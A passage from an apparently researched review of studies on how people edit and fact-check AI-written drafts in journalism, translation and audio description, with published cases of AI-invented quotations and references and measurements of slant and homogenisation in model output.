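The label changed the kind of edits that more educated participants made. Da Silva and colleagues grouped the keystrokes into bursts of continuous work on one spot. When participants with at least a master's degree did not know the source of the AI abstracts, about 38% of their bursts were restructuring, which means reworking a sentence or more. When they knew the source, restructuring fell to 22%, and substituting words and phrases rose from about 23% to 41%. The label had the opposite effect on human abstracts. Da Silva and colleagues attribute the pattern to a stigma against AI text, though one might expect people who look down on a draft to restructure it more. They may have thought it wasn't worth the effort. An editor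 who only substitutes words keeps the model's selection and order of material.

Having a second model revise the draft may not help much. Da Silva and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 revise the original abstracts, using the style features as a guide. The models improved agency, economy and structure but not coherence, so they mostly strengthened what the AI abstracts already did well.

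### Errors that stay in a good draft

In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which editors can check the text against the video. They asked 30 novices to prepare audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what a video shows. Each participant described one short video from scratch and edited AI drafts for four others. Two of the drafts came from a simple instruction to describe the scene, and two came from a system that also used professional guidelines, the soundtrack and the descriptions of earlier scenes.

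Participants took about 14 minutes to edit the better drafts and 31 to edit the weaker ones, compared with 38 to work from scratch. They kept 93% of the better drafts and 67% of the weaker ones, on a measure that counts timing and playback as well as wording. Much of the lighter editing of the better drafts was justified. Participants deleted an average of 1.1 clips from a better draft and 11.3 from a weaker one, and more than 80% of the deleted clips repeated others nearby.

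But the better drafts also had errors, and most of the editors kept them. In an origami video, the draft told viewers to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed a 90-degree turn, and one of 13 editors corrected it. In a neuroscience lesson, the draft put a circle around the wrong part of a neuron, and two of 15 editors revised the sentence. Participants did correct a wrong fold in the same origami video, so they were not accepting the text unchecked. The researchers suggest that editors catch errors that are conspicuous and easy to verify, much as participants in the emissions task caught misspelt values more often than broken rules.

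A cooking video displayed an instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, which both drafts left out. Of the 16 people who wrote from scratch, 14 included it, compared with five of the eight who edited the better draft and one of the six who edited the weaker one. The editors' failure to add it looks like an error of omission, and the difference between the two groups of editors is evidence against the idea that a better draft always makes people less careful. Do and colleagues point out that editors of the weaker draft had far more to correct, which may have used up their attention. The groups were so small, though, that two or three different answers would change the pattern.

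The evidence for anchoring is weaker. In a clip from the animated film *Tangled*, one participant added that a character hides behind a clothes hanger, which the weak draft had missed. But the participant still called her "the woman", as the draft did, although she is Rapunzel, the heroine. Nobody described this clip from scratch, so it is hard to know whether the draft caused that choice. The example still shows that a person can correct a draft and keep its wording in the same sentence. An editor of the rent story could add the missing tenants' union and keep the draft's description of the cap as a burden on investment.

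Editors can also introduce errors of their own. One participant changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup", although the video showed only an unidentified red sauce.

### Post-editing in translation

Translators have worked from machine drafts for much longer than journalists have. In post-editing, a translator revises a machine translation instead of writing one from scratch, which saves time. Post-editese is the name for any features that set the results apart from ordinary human translations. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, looked for them in three collections of news texts and subtitles, using simple measures. For variety of vocabulary he used the type-token ratio:

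type-token ratio = number of different words ÷ total number of words

"The council capped the rents" has five words, four of them different, so its ratio is 0.8.

In all six of Toral's comparisons, translations from scratch had the highest ratio of distinct words to total words, and raw machine translations had the lowest. Post-edited translations fell in between, with ratios 1.2% to 4.8% below those of translations from scratch. In the five comparisons where editors had started from the output of the systems Toral measured, they recovered between about 30% and 81% of the variety lost in machine translation. Compared with translations from scratch, post-edited texts also had a smaller share of content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and followed the source language's typical order of word classes more closely. Toral argues that the machine's draft primes the translator, leaving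 a "footprint" in the edited text.

These differences are small, and some may have other causes. In the subtitles, for instance, professionals did the post-editing, while volunteers may have done the translations from scratch. Toral notes that post-edited translations have usually had as few errors as translations from scratch, or fewer. He also cites a 2017 study by Daems and colleagues, in which neither translation students nor software could pick out post-edited news. Less varied vocabulary is sometimes better, too, since a technical manual should use the same word for the same part. Toral did not test whether several post-edited versions of one text resemble each other more than several translations from scratch. He left that comparison, the most important one for homogenisation, to later work.

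These findings concern older translation systems, and research on LLMs supports part of them. In *Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation*, Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove (2026) had four multilingual models translate 1,000 English sentences each from news, literature and poetry into Dutch. The literary translations had a rich vocabulary, but the news and poetry translations did not. Software could easily tell human translations from machine ones but had more trouble telling the models apart, so switching models may bring less variety than a publisher hopes for. Shterionov and colleagues also warn against comparing one AI text with one human text, because a model can use many words within a text and still make the same choices in every text it produces.

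Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, tested how editing changes a machine translation. GPT-5 translated a British newspaper editorial into French twice, once after a plain request and once after a request for varied vocabulary and natural French. Twelve translation students then edited the drafts in class, six for each version. The second draft started with more varied vocabulary, with a type-token ratio of 0.534 against 0.506. In this small test, editing left that gap almost unchanged, at 0.530 against 0.503, but the two sets of edited texts no longer differed reliably in how closely their sentences followed the English.

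The students with the more idiomatic draft also made fewer edits, corrected fewer errors and left more in place. This bears on the question the abstracts left open, because students did less editing on the draft that read better even though it still contained errors. The evidence comes from only one editorial, and the two drafts contained different errors, which may not have been equally hard to see.

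In *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026), post-editing brought machine translations closer to the emotional tone of human ones, but the edited GPT-3.5 version preserved the emotional high points better than the edited GPT-4 version. The paper's explanation is that the weaker draft led translators to revise more substantially. This is plausible and fits the result for the French editorial, but not the result for the baking powder.

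Revision can also add nearly as many errors as it removes. In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026), 20 students edited ChatGPT's Spanish version of a 127-word German news report on inflation. The researchers counted 67 errors in the drafts. The students corrected 37, left 23 as they were and replaced seven with different errors. They also introduced 28 errors into passages that had been correct, and made 37 harmless but unnecessary changes. By this count, the edited texts still contained 58 errors.

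The students were still learning German, so professionals would presumably do better. The totals also come from only 12 of the students. The other eight have no recorded errors, not even corrected ones, which is odd because everyone used the same instruction and received nearly the same draft. The finding that editors both miss errors and create them is more dependable than the exact ratio between the two.

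### What edit distance can and cannot show

Edit distance is an attractive measure of how well someone checked a text because it is easy to compute and hard to dispute. It works best when people receive the same draft under different labels, as in the experiment with abstracts. The quality of the draft is then constant, so any difference in editing must come from the label or from chance. When the drafts differ, a small edit distance can mean either that the editor was careless or that the draft was good.

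Low editing rates are normal even for human writing. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), people edited translations without knowing who or what had produced them. In the German-English set, they changed 37 of 150 machine-translated segments and a smaller share of the human-translated ones. Someone who saw only the figure for machine translation might have attributed it to automation bias.

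Editors who change more of a draft don't necessarily edit it better. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) compares human post-editors, who changed 52.2% of segments, with LLMs that revised human drafts and overwrote 87% to 99% of them. People were slightly more likely to revise segments that needed work because they were too literal, though the correlation was very weak (0.03). The models were less likely to revise a segment when it was too literal.

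The size of a change has little to do with its importance. Correcting 45 degrees to 90 takes two characters, while deleting a redundant clip can take a hundred. Do and colleagues tried to improve on edit distance with an index that adds timing, playback and similarity of meaning. The index correlated slightly better with the time people spent (0.71) than edit distance did (0.68). But time spent doesn't measure accuracy, and the researchers note that repetitive deletions can score high while a careful repair scores low.

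Some checking leaves no trace in the text. If the editor of the rent story phones the council member to check a quotation and it is genuine, she has done what her publisher wants, but her edit distance is zero, the same as that of a colleague who never read the draft. To tell them apart, the publisher would need a record of what each of them looked up, or would have to test them on a draft with known errors.

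Edit distance is more useful for studying homogenisation, because it measures how much of the model's wording survives. But it doesn't capture content. An editor who reworded every sentence would produce a large edit distance without changing whose views the story reports.

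## Newsroom observation, surveys and published mistakes

Publishers seldom record what their editors look up, so most evidence about checking in newsrooms is indirect. Researchers have compared chatbot logs with published articles, watched journalists at work and asked them about their habits. Corrections and retractions give details of cases where checking failed. This evidence is closer to ordinary publishing than the experiments are, but researchers don't have a list of the errors in the text, as they did in the experiments.

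### Chatbot logs and the articles that followed

Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking News*, paired a model's drafts with the articles that newsrooms made from them. They searched WildChat, a public collection of about 650,000 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gathered by offering people free use of the models. Some users worked for two small news outlets, one in southern California and one covering a small Mediterranean country. The researchers searched the outlets' websites for articles that closely resembled the drafts and found 111 matches.

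In 83% of the requests, the journalists asked the model to write an article. They pasted in press releases, interview transcripts, other outlets' stories and what looked like private correspondence. One user asked for a new article based on another outlet's story and added, "do not make it obvious you are taking information from them".

To estimate how much the journalists changed, Brigham and colleagues used ROUGE-L, a standard score for comparing texts. It depends on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other:

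ROUGE-L recall = words in the longest common subsequence ÷ words in the model's draft

If the draft of the rent story begins "The council voted on Tuesday to cap rents" and the editor changes this to "The council voted late on Tuesday to limit rents", seven of the draft's eight words remain in the same order. The score is therefore 7/8, or about 0.88. Replacing "cap" lowered the score, but adding "late" did not.

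The median score was 0.62, so a typical article kept about three-fifths of the model's words in their original order. The California outlet published 48 of its 79 matched articles the day after the conversation, and the Mediterranean outlet published 19 of its 32 on the day of the conversation. Brigham and colleagues conclude that the journalists intervened little.

That is probably right about the wording, though the median may be somewhat high. The researchers found the articles by searching for similar text, so they probably missed any that journalists had heavily rewritten. Two articles about the same event also share many words such as "the" and "of" in the same order, even when written independently. Where a model had copied from a press release, a small outlet might have printed the same sentences without using AI. The score also ignores additions, so a reporter could have added ten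 paragraphs without lowering it.

The logs are much weaker evidence about whether journalists checked the text. A day is enough time to phone everyone quoted in a local story, but the journalists may have checked nothing. ROUGE-L, like edit distance, gives a sentence the same score whether someone verified it or nobody read it. The two outlets may also be atypical, since journalists who paste confidential messages into a public research chatbot could well be less careful than most, and the models are long out of date. The study does establish that some newsrooms were already publishing largely machine-written articles within a day or so of asking for them.

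### Fourteen weeks with an editor

A log can't show why a journalist kept a sentence. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, the study in which professional journalists missed errors in their video scripts, comes closer to showing this because its researchers could ask the journalists. Its main part followed five student journalists for 14 weeks as they turned local news articles into short TikTok videos. They used ReelFramer, a tool built on GPT-4 that suggests characters, a premise and a script. A faculty member acted as editor, reviewing the videos at weekly meetings and deciding which to publish. The students made 26 videos, 20 of them with the tool, and the editor published 16.

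The students said they rewrote about half of each AI script, but many faults survived. The editor recorded 15 major problems, which required refilming the whole video, and 19 minor ones. She traced 11 of the major problems and 15 of the minor ones to the tool. The students had spoken these lines on camera, so they can't have skimmed past them. One script contained the phrase "a little bird told me", an odd way for a news report to introduce information. When the editor asked why they had kept such phrases, they typically answered, "I guess it seemed OK".

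Two professional television journalists did no better in a shorter study with the same tool. They filmed four major and five minor problems that came from the AI. One script had a character propose "training my own railings", and the editor asked whether this was a local expression. "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing," the journalist replied, which is a clear example of automation bias. The researchers suggest that journalists deferred to the tool because they were new to making this kind of video, but inexperience with video doesn't explain why the journalist accepted such a strange phrase.

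The most common major problem was a slant in tone. The tool made stories about homelessness and domestic violence sound "quirky", and made a story about a small town's award for charm sound like an advertisement. The editor may have recognised the slant more easily because she saw every student's scripts, while each student worked mainly on one script at a time.

These counts don't show that the tool made the videos worse. The students used it for most of their work, so most of the problems would appear in that work anyway. The editor also blamed the AI for any mistake that began in its draft, even if a student had since edited the script. One student made three videos without the tool, and all three contained too little information to publish. The researchers had also set up this newsroom themselves, and one of them was the editor. A busy newsroom may not have anyone with the time to review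 each item so patiently.

The journalists improved with practice and criticism. Both professionals needed no edits by their third video, and one student reached that point with her fifth, although another was still making major mistakes at that stage. The study can't separate the effect of the editor's comments from that of experience with the tool. The journalists learned to anticipate what this particular tool would get wrong.

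### What journalists can report about themselves

Surveys can cover many more newsrooms than researchers can watch. Brigham and colleagues cite one by Diakopoulos and colleagues, who asked 292 people in the news industry about generative AI and found that they were already using it for tasks such as producing content. Such answers are a reasonable guide to which tasks people give to a model.

Surveys are a poor guide to how well people check AI-generated text. A journalist can't report errors she didn't notice. If she says "I always check", she might phone each person quoted or just read the draft through once. If her employer forbids AI-written text, she could also lose her job for answering honestly. The doctors in Biro's experiment could truthfully have told a survey that they reviewed the drafts before sending them, but they still missed two-thirds of the errors.

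A publisher's public statement about its checking can be unreliable. *AI in journalism*, Press Gazette's running list of AI failures in the news business (Tobitt, 2026), describes how the publisher of *Elle* and *Marie Claire* in Belgium ran AI articles under the names of journalists who did not exist. An executive told the broadcaster VRT that the articles "have not been editorially reviewed", but a notice on them now says that the editorial team reviewed and edited them. The company's answer to a survey about its checking would therefore have depended on which employee filled it in.

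### When the writer knew about the machine

Only people who knew that a model was involved in a published mistake can have shown automation bias, and who knew varies from case to case. A freelancer may trust the model too much, while an editor who does not know that a model was used is trusting the freelancer.

The clearest case of knowing reliance comes from *The New York Times*. In April 2026 it reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had secured a majority, and quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as telling the "turncoats" who had joined Carney's party to resign their seats. Cyca (2026) recounts in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* that the reporter, the paper's Canada bureau chief, had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool gave her links to a video of a speech and what it presented as quotations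 from it, one of which went into the article.

A reader did the missing check the next day by looking up Poilievre's speeches from March, the month given in the article. She then asked the reporter on Bluesky where the words came from. The *Times* corrected the article on 1 May, more than two weeks later, and a spokesperson explained that the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly. The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, describes the remark as a summary of Poilievre's views "that A.I. rendered as a quotation". The article now quotes a speech from April, in which he did not use the word "turncoats".

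This is an error of commission in almost the original sense, because the reporter followed the aid although she had a link to evidence that contradicted it. The *Times* said she should have checked. Its policy also requires editors to review material produced with AI, but neither the correction nor the spokesperson's statement explained what the editors had done. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the paper later reminded its freelancers of its rules, although a staff member had made the mistake.

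A similar error at Ars Technica, a technology news site, is harder to classify. A reporter tried to use an AI tool to extract exact passages from an engineer's blog post. When the tool would not process the post, he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He later told readers that a paraphrase had ended up in his notes during this process, and that he had used it as a quotation without checking the blog. He was ill that day and, 404 Media reported, rushing to finish. The article had two bylines, but the false quotations were still published. The reporter may not have trusted ChatGPT. He may just have lost track of which words were the engineer's, which becomes more likely with each tool used to process the notes.

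Steven Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude in researching, writing and editing *The Future of Truth*, his book about AI and truth, and disclosed this in the acknowledgements. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) describes five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, during which editors and proofreaders challenged his citations. He later found 26 faulty quotations in the book.

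The errors emerged within a week of publication, after a *New York Times* reporter asked for the source of one quotation. The newspaper's article *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* gave several examples. The technology journalist Kara Swisher had never said the words the book attributed to her. Two quotations attributed to a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett did not appear in it, and she said they were also wrong. A remark by Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, was genuine but came from a radio interview, not the book that Rosenbaum cited. A quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre was half real and half invented. McIntyre told the newspaper that the ideas agreed with his work but that, to his knowledge, he had never used one of the phrases.

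McIntyre's case shows that reading is not enough, because an editor who knew his views well would have had less reason to query the sentence than one who had never heard of him. The only reliable check was to find the original and compare the words.

Rosenbaum says the obvious errors, such as dead links and false reference numbers, were easy to catch, while those that read well survived. He has an interest in describing the remaining errors as hard to spot, but his account agrees with the emissions experiment, where people also caught the obvious errors most often. He also writes that AI "fixed" some quotations while he was editing the book. If so, AI could have changed a correct quotation after a proofreader had checked it, so checking only protects the text if nobody runs it through a model afterwards.

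It isn't clear that the book's editors showed any automation bias. They may have known that Rosenbaum used AI but not for which sentences, in which case they were relying on the author. Their 4,000 changes are further evidence that heavy editing and verification are different activities.

Errors can get through even in very short texts. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that the Daily Beast, a political tabloid, experimented with AI for writing "cheats", its 150-word summaries of news stories, and that an error got through despite the guardrails. An editor can read 150 words in under a minute, but checking them requires reading the original story, which uses up much of the time the model saved.

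Some writers carried on after they had seen the problem for themselves. Knowing about the danger did not protect them, just as the experimenters' warning did not protect the students at the flight display. Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, used several chatbots to summarise reports for his blog about journalism and then worked from the summaries. He told readers that in late 2025 he had noticed AI-generated quotations in two of his articles, but he did not correct them. The editor of the technology site WinBuzzer published invented quotations from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. When the group complained, he replied that he had himself noticed his AI tools making up quotations from it.

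In other cases, nobody may have checked the text at all. The Danish newspaper *Politiken* printed an AI-generated fact box that was wrong about an author's prizes and books. Its editor-in-chief said that someone had used an open AI tool instead of the paper's own, which draws on its archive, and that nobody had verified the result. Whoever skipped the check may have trusted the tool too much, been short of time or been unaware of the rule. Corrections rarely include enough information to identify the reason.

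### When the editors did not know

The best-known failure of 2025 was a summer reading list that credited real authors with books that did not exist. A freelancer used an AI agent to write it for King Features, a Hearst-owned company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. The *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* both published the list in a summer supplement after very little checking. King Features stated that it had a strict policy against creating content with AI and that the freelancer had not disclosed his use of it.

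The *Sun-Times* admitted that the supplement had gone into the paper "without review from our editorial team" and without any sign that it came from outside. Its editors did not look at the text, so they can't have deferred to a machine. Only the freelancer fits the definition of automation bias. He could have caught the errors in a few minutes by searching for each title, and he called the episode "a really bad error on my part". The *Sun-Times* now requires licensed material to meet its editorial standards and carry a clear label.

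A freelance book reviewer for *The New York Times* used an AI tool on his draft, and the tool inserted material from a review of the same book in *The Guardian*. He did not notice, and neither did the paper until a reader pointed out the resemblance. An editor would have needed to know the *Guardian* review to spot the copying. The copied sentences might have been accurate and well written, with none of the usual signs of a bad draft.

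Scientific journals have a comparable problem with references. In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial about attacks on academic freedom. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026) reports that the editorial's references included nonexistent articles, wrong journals and inaccurate author names. The journal's two editors and deputy editor, who would normally question a submission, had written the piece themselves. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked them for more information and retracted the editorial on 12 November after their replies did not resolve its concerns.

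LLMs are known to invent references, so a model is the most likely source of the errors. But the three authors could not explain how the errors got there, which makes the case weak evidence of automation bias. It is better evidence about the journal's process. Looking up the references would have shown that cited articles did not exist, yet the editorial stayed in print for about six months.

Some well-publicised cases involve no known factual error. A Harvard economist used AI to condense an opinion article before he sent it to the *Financial Times*, and the paper added a note saying that this broke its code of conduct. Two weeks later, *The Wall Street Journal* defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI, on the grounds that it expressed his genuine opinion. Tobitt includes both cases in her list, so the number of entries measures embarrassments and disputes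 rather than errors that editors missed.

### Invented authors and experts

In June 2026 *Science* magazine published an article about the heartbeat and the brain by someone posing as Caroline Williams, an established British freelance journalist. Software later indicated that the impostor had relied heavily on AI for the pitch and first draft. The magazine's editors had communicated with the impostor only by email. They removed the article three months later, after one of them saw the real Williams's warnings online.

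The editors seem to have handled the text fairly well. Williams, who saw the original draft, called it badly written and said that several rounds of editing had made it publishable. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* describes the published piece as accurate. The magazine was more cautious in its own note, saying that it had found no specific errors so far but that two of the quotations had already appeared in other writers' stories. *Science* failed to check a person's identity. A better method of reviewing machine-written prose would not have helped, because the editors did not know they were reading any.

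Trust in an invented author can also spread from one publication to the next. Policy Options (2026), a Canadian magazine, removed an article by "Daniel Robson" after it could not resolve concerns about his identity. Its editor had accepted the piece partly because other Canadian outlets had already published Robson. The editor called this "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential". Robson had also cooperated with nearly a month of feedback and editing. Willingness to revise used to be a fair sign of a serious contributor, but revising with a model takes almost no effort.

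Fake experts reach print differently, through quotes in articles that reporters otherwise write themselves. Tobitt describes a supposed art therapist whom outlets including *Forbes* and *Glamour* quoted more than 30 times on subjects from retirement to calming a dog with paint. A service that connects journalists with experts deleted her profile after finding that its details were false. These reporters trusted a source, and perhaps the service that vouched for her, rather than a machine.

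### What a list of failures leaves out

Even a long list of failures can't show how often checking works, because nobody publishes a notice when an editor catches an invented quotation before it goes to print. To find that out, someone has to examine every article in a set, including those that nobody has complained about.

In January 2023, the technology site CNET audited 77 short explainers on personal finance that its editors had produced with an AI tool, after critics found errors in one of them. The editors had written the outlines first, then expanded and edited the drafts. CNET corrected 41 of the explainers, or 53%. A small number needed substantial correction, and others had incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague language. In Vandermeersch's case, another journalist checked 53 blog posts and could not verify quotations in 15 of them, or 28%.

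Both figures come from writers who had already been caught, so the rates elsewhere are probably lower. CNET's tool is also nearly four years old. More importantly, the 77 articles made up only about 1% of what CNET published in that period, and CNET did not report a similar audit of the other 99%, which might also have contained transposed numbers.

Journalists made plenty of mistakes before they had LLMs. Cyca recalls that the *Times* has called Vancouver Island "Victoria Island" at least three times, and that a story she edited repeated an official press release's wrong figure for the size of a protected area. Jayson Blair, who left the *Times* in 2003, regularly invented details. To find out whether AI-assisted articles contain mistakes more often, a publisher would have to draw random samples of articles made with and without a model, match them for subject and length, and give them to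 fact-checkers who don't know which are which.

The published cases are also a skewed sample of the errors. Most involve invented quotations, partly because the person quoted can deny them. The engineer in the Ars Technica story protested on his own blog. The journalist who investigated Vandermeersch could ask people whether they had said what Vandermeersch attributed to them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) recounts this from the point of view of one of the people misquoted. Smaller errors attract less attention. Columbia Journalism Review reports that evening news round-ups at *The Sacramento Bee*, produced with the publisher's AI tool, have mixed up the days of the week, a mistake few readers would report.

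Slant is even less likely to lead to a correction. If the rent story ran with its five original sources, the tenants' union could complain about being left out, but the newspaper could reply that no article has room for everyone. So the scarcity of such cases in a list of AI failures is no reason to think slant is rare.

Several publications have printed remarks that a chatbot addressed to its user, a kind of mistake that comes close to a planted error. In the middle of an article about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, *The Telegraph* apparently printed an offer of two more subheadings that would "maintain that authoritative, broadsheet pace". *Marie Claire Australia* left in a comment on which wording sounded "more magazine-style". Readers need no knowledge of the subject to see that such remarks don't belong, so it is fair to infer that no one read the final versions attentively. The Australian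 magazine's publisher insisted that the reporter had followed its AI policy, which may well be true, but the comment still reached readers.

### Fifty-two articles in a day

Even without a count of errors, the time available to find them can be estimated from the volume of output. On 8 October 2026, the business site Quartz published at least 52 articles under a single byline. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter writing 50+ stories*, puts this writer's output at around 20,000 words a day. Most of the site's AI-assisted content is rewritten from other sources.

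If one person did all this in eight hours without a break, each article took about nine minutes. The articles average about 385 words, so reading one once, at 250 words a minute, takes a minute and a half. That leaves less than eight minutes to choose the story, read the original, instruct the model, correct the draft and publish it. If the writer used all of that time to check facts, an article with ten checkable statements would get about 46 seconds per statement. In the audio-description experiment by Do and colleagues, people spent about 14 minutes editing a good draft for one short video.

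Conditions may be better than this. Colleagues may check the articles, some may have been ready the day before, and the byline may cover the work of several people. Waugh's figures cover output and don't count mistakes. Rewrites are also easier to check than original reporting, since the writer has the source open and can compare names and numbers in seconds.

Comparing a rewrite with its source catches only the errors that the rewriting introduced. In the two weeks before the *Times* corrected its story about Carney, a writer at another site could have summarised the story, checked every line against it and passed the invented quotation attributed to Poilievre as accurate.

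## How one model's slant can spread across many articles

A shared model can also put the same error or slant into many articles whose writers have never seen each other's work. Whether this happens depends on how often models make errors or slant their text, and on whether they do so in the same way across requests and across different companies' models.

Researchers measure a model's slant by prompting it and examining its output. This lets them test thousands of texts cheaply, but the results describe unedited drafts, which may differ from what readers see.

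### Errors in answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, which means adding a point of view that the source does not contain.

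They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, such as citing a page that did not support the claim, were the most common, at 31%. About 20% had significant problems with accuracy, and 14% lacked context. Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

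These rates don't carry over to drafting, because the assistants had to find their own sources. An editor often gives a model a press release or a reporter's notes, which would avoid many of the sourcing problems. The broadcasters also had a stake in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. The assistants have changed since then, although Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure in July 2026.

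A newer test had better results on a narrower measure. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots each answered 150 factual questions about emerging news every day for 14 days, and 88.1% of the 12,600 answers were correct. The best models reached about 95%. Gemini 3 Flash was wrong about once in 22 questions, and GPT-5 about once in seven. A correct answer can still cite the wrong page or leave out one side, so comparing the two tests doesn't show how much the models improved in between.

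A 5% error rate does less damage if the errors differ from article to article than if they are all the same. The EBU's results suggest that some subjects are difficult for several assistants. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of the answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, but in only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. Still, the assistants may have given different wrong answers about the earthquake.

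*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a clearer case of a shared error. The charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. Newspapers in Cardiff and Belfast could use different chatbots and both print a rule that applies only in England.

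### Political, gender and cultural slant

Measurements of slant depend on what a text is compared with. In a 2024 article in *Scientific Reports*, Fang and colleagues gave seven models headlines from *The New York Times* and Reuters, and compared the resulting articles with the originals. All seven models showed gender and racial bias, notably against women and Black people, and ChatGPT showed the least. The models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The researchers also treated the two outlets' coverage as neutral, which it may not be.

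Röttger and colleagues' *IssueBench* (2025) is a set of 2.49 million realistic requests for help with writing about 212 political issues. The models they tested often favoured one position on an issue, and different models tended to favour the same one. On some issues, all of them were closer to the views of Democratic voters in the United States than to those of Republican voters. This doesn't make their texts wrong, and a model given a reporter's notes may lean less than one given only a topic. But if models from different companies lean the same way, their slants can add up across publications.

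*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models for cultural slant. It had them write in English about people and events from particular countries, then compared their claims with the English and local-language Wikipedias. For five of eight countries, the models reflected the English version significantly more than the local one. The reverse did not happen for any country.

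A model answering a request in English draws on English-language sources, so a profile of a foreign politician may contain mostly what English-speaking writers found interesting about her.

None of these three tests measured which facts and sources a model drops from a reporter's notes. Such a test would be the most useful one for the editor of the rent story.

### Leads with fewer names and quotations

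Drafts can also leave out the same thing. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles with versions that two generations of models wrote from only the headline and the first three words. The older models, from 2023, had not been tuned to follow instructions, so they continued the text. The newer ones, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, were told to write a news lead of two or three sentences.

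The researchers used software to identify the grammatical constructions in each text, and calculated how varied they were. The journalists used the widest variety of constructions and the newer models the narrowest. The researchers also compared the types of word in each text, classified by how they behave in a sentence. The older models used a wider variety of these than the journalists did, but the newer models again used a narrower one. The newer models also wrote fewer short sentences. Only 1% to 4% of their sentences had 15 words or fewer, counting punctuation marks as words, compared with about a third of the journalists' sentences.

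Gude and colleagues attribute much of the decline to a lack of specifics such as names, dates and measurements. The journalists used more proper names and more phrases that attribute claims, such as "Critics said". GPT-4o produced very few quotations, perhaps because its developers had trained it to avoid making things up.

However, the models had only a headline and three words to work from, so they had nobody to quote and had to either be vague or invent something. They might name more people if they had a reporter's notes. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the models' age from the effect of tuning, and the instruction may have encouraged longer sentences.

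Vague wording is safer than invented detail, but it can still favour one side. Suppose a lead about the rent cap reads "Critics argue that the measure could reduce investment". Readers don't learn that the critics are a landlords' association. If models habitually write this way, the same kind of information will be missing from many articles.

### The range of claims

Wright and colleagues also measured how many different things models tell people about a subject. For each of 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall, they sent the models 200 differently worded requests. Software split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same. The researchers then calculated an effective number of claims:

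effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is one distinct claim's share of the output, and the sum runs over all the claims. If a model makes four claims equally often, the effective number is 4. If one claim takes up 97% of the output and three others take up 1% each, the effective number is about 1.2.

Newer models mostly made a wider range of claims than older ones, with the Qwen family as the exception. This counts against the view that model output is steadily narrowing. GPT-5 had the widest range of any model tested, averaging 2,621 effective claims per topic. But the top Google results, up to 40 pages per topic, averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more. The real gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was less complete than the sample of model responses.

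Access to search results made the models' claims more varied. It added about 657 effective claims to an average of 940, and helped most on topics where the search results were diverse. This is encouraging for newsrooms that give models plenty of documents, but a model that receives only one press release doesn't have that variety.

Larger models made fewer distinct claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more and so repeat the same material. Smaller models may also make more mistakes, which would raise their count because the measure includes false claims, so a wider range of claims is not always better.

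The results are compatible with those of Gude and colleagues, who measured grammar and types of word rather than claims. Their older models were also untuned, while Wright and colleagues compared only tuned models. A newsroom may see less variety than either study found if it sends every story to the model with the same instruction.

### Whether a different model gives a different draft

Publishers could avoid a common slant by using different models, but only if the models make different choices. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 22 models and 102 people three creativity tests: thinking of uses for objects such as a fork, writing a chain of associated words, and listing ten unrelated words. Scored individually, the models did as well as people or better. But the models' answers resembled each other much more than the people's did, even when the comparison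 included only seven models from different developers. A prompt that encouraged creativity made their answers only slightly more varied.

Such lists suit this comparison better than essays do, because similar sentence structures can't make them look alike. The comparison may understate the difference, since any participants who secretly used an LLM would have made the human answers more similar. But listing unusual uses for a fork is very different from writing news, where the facts limit what both people and models can write.

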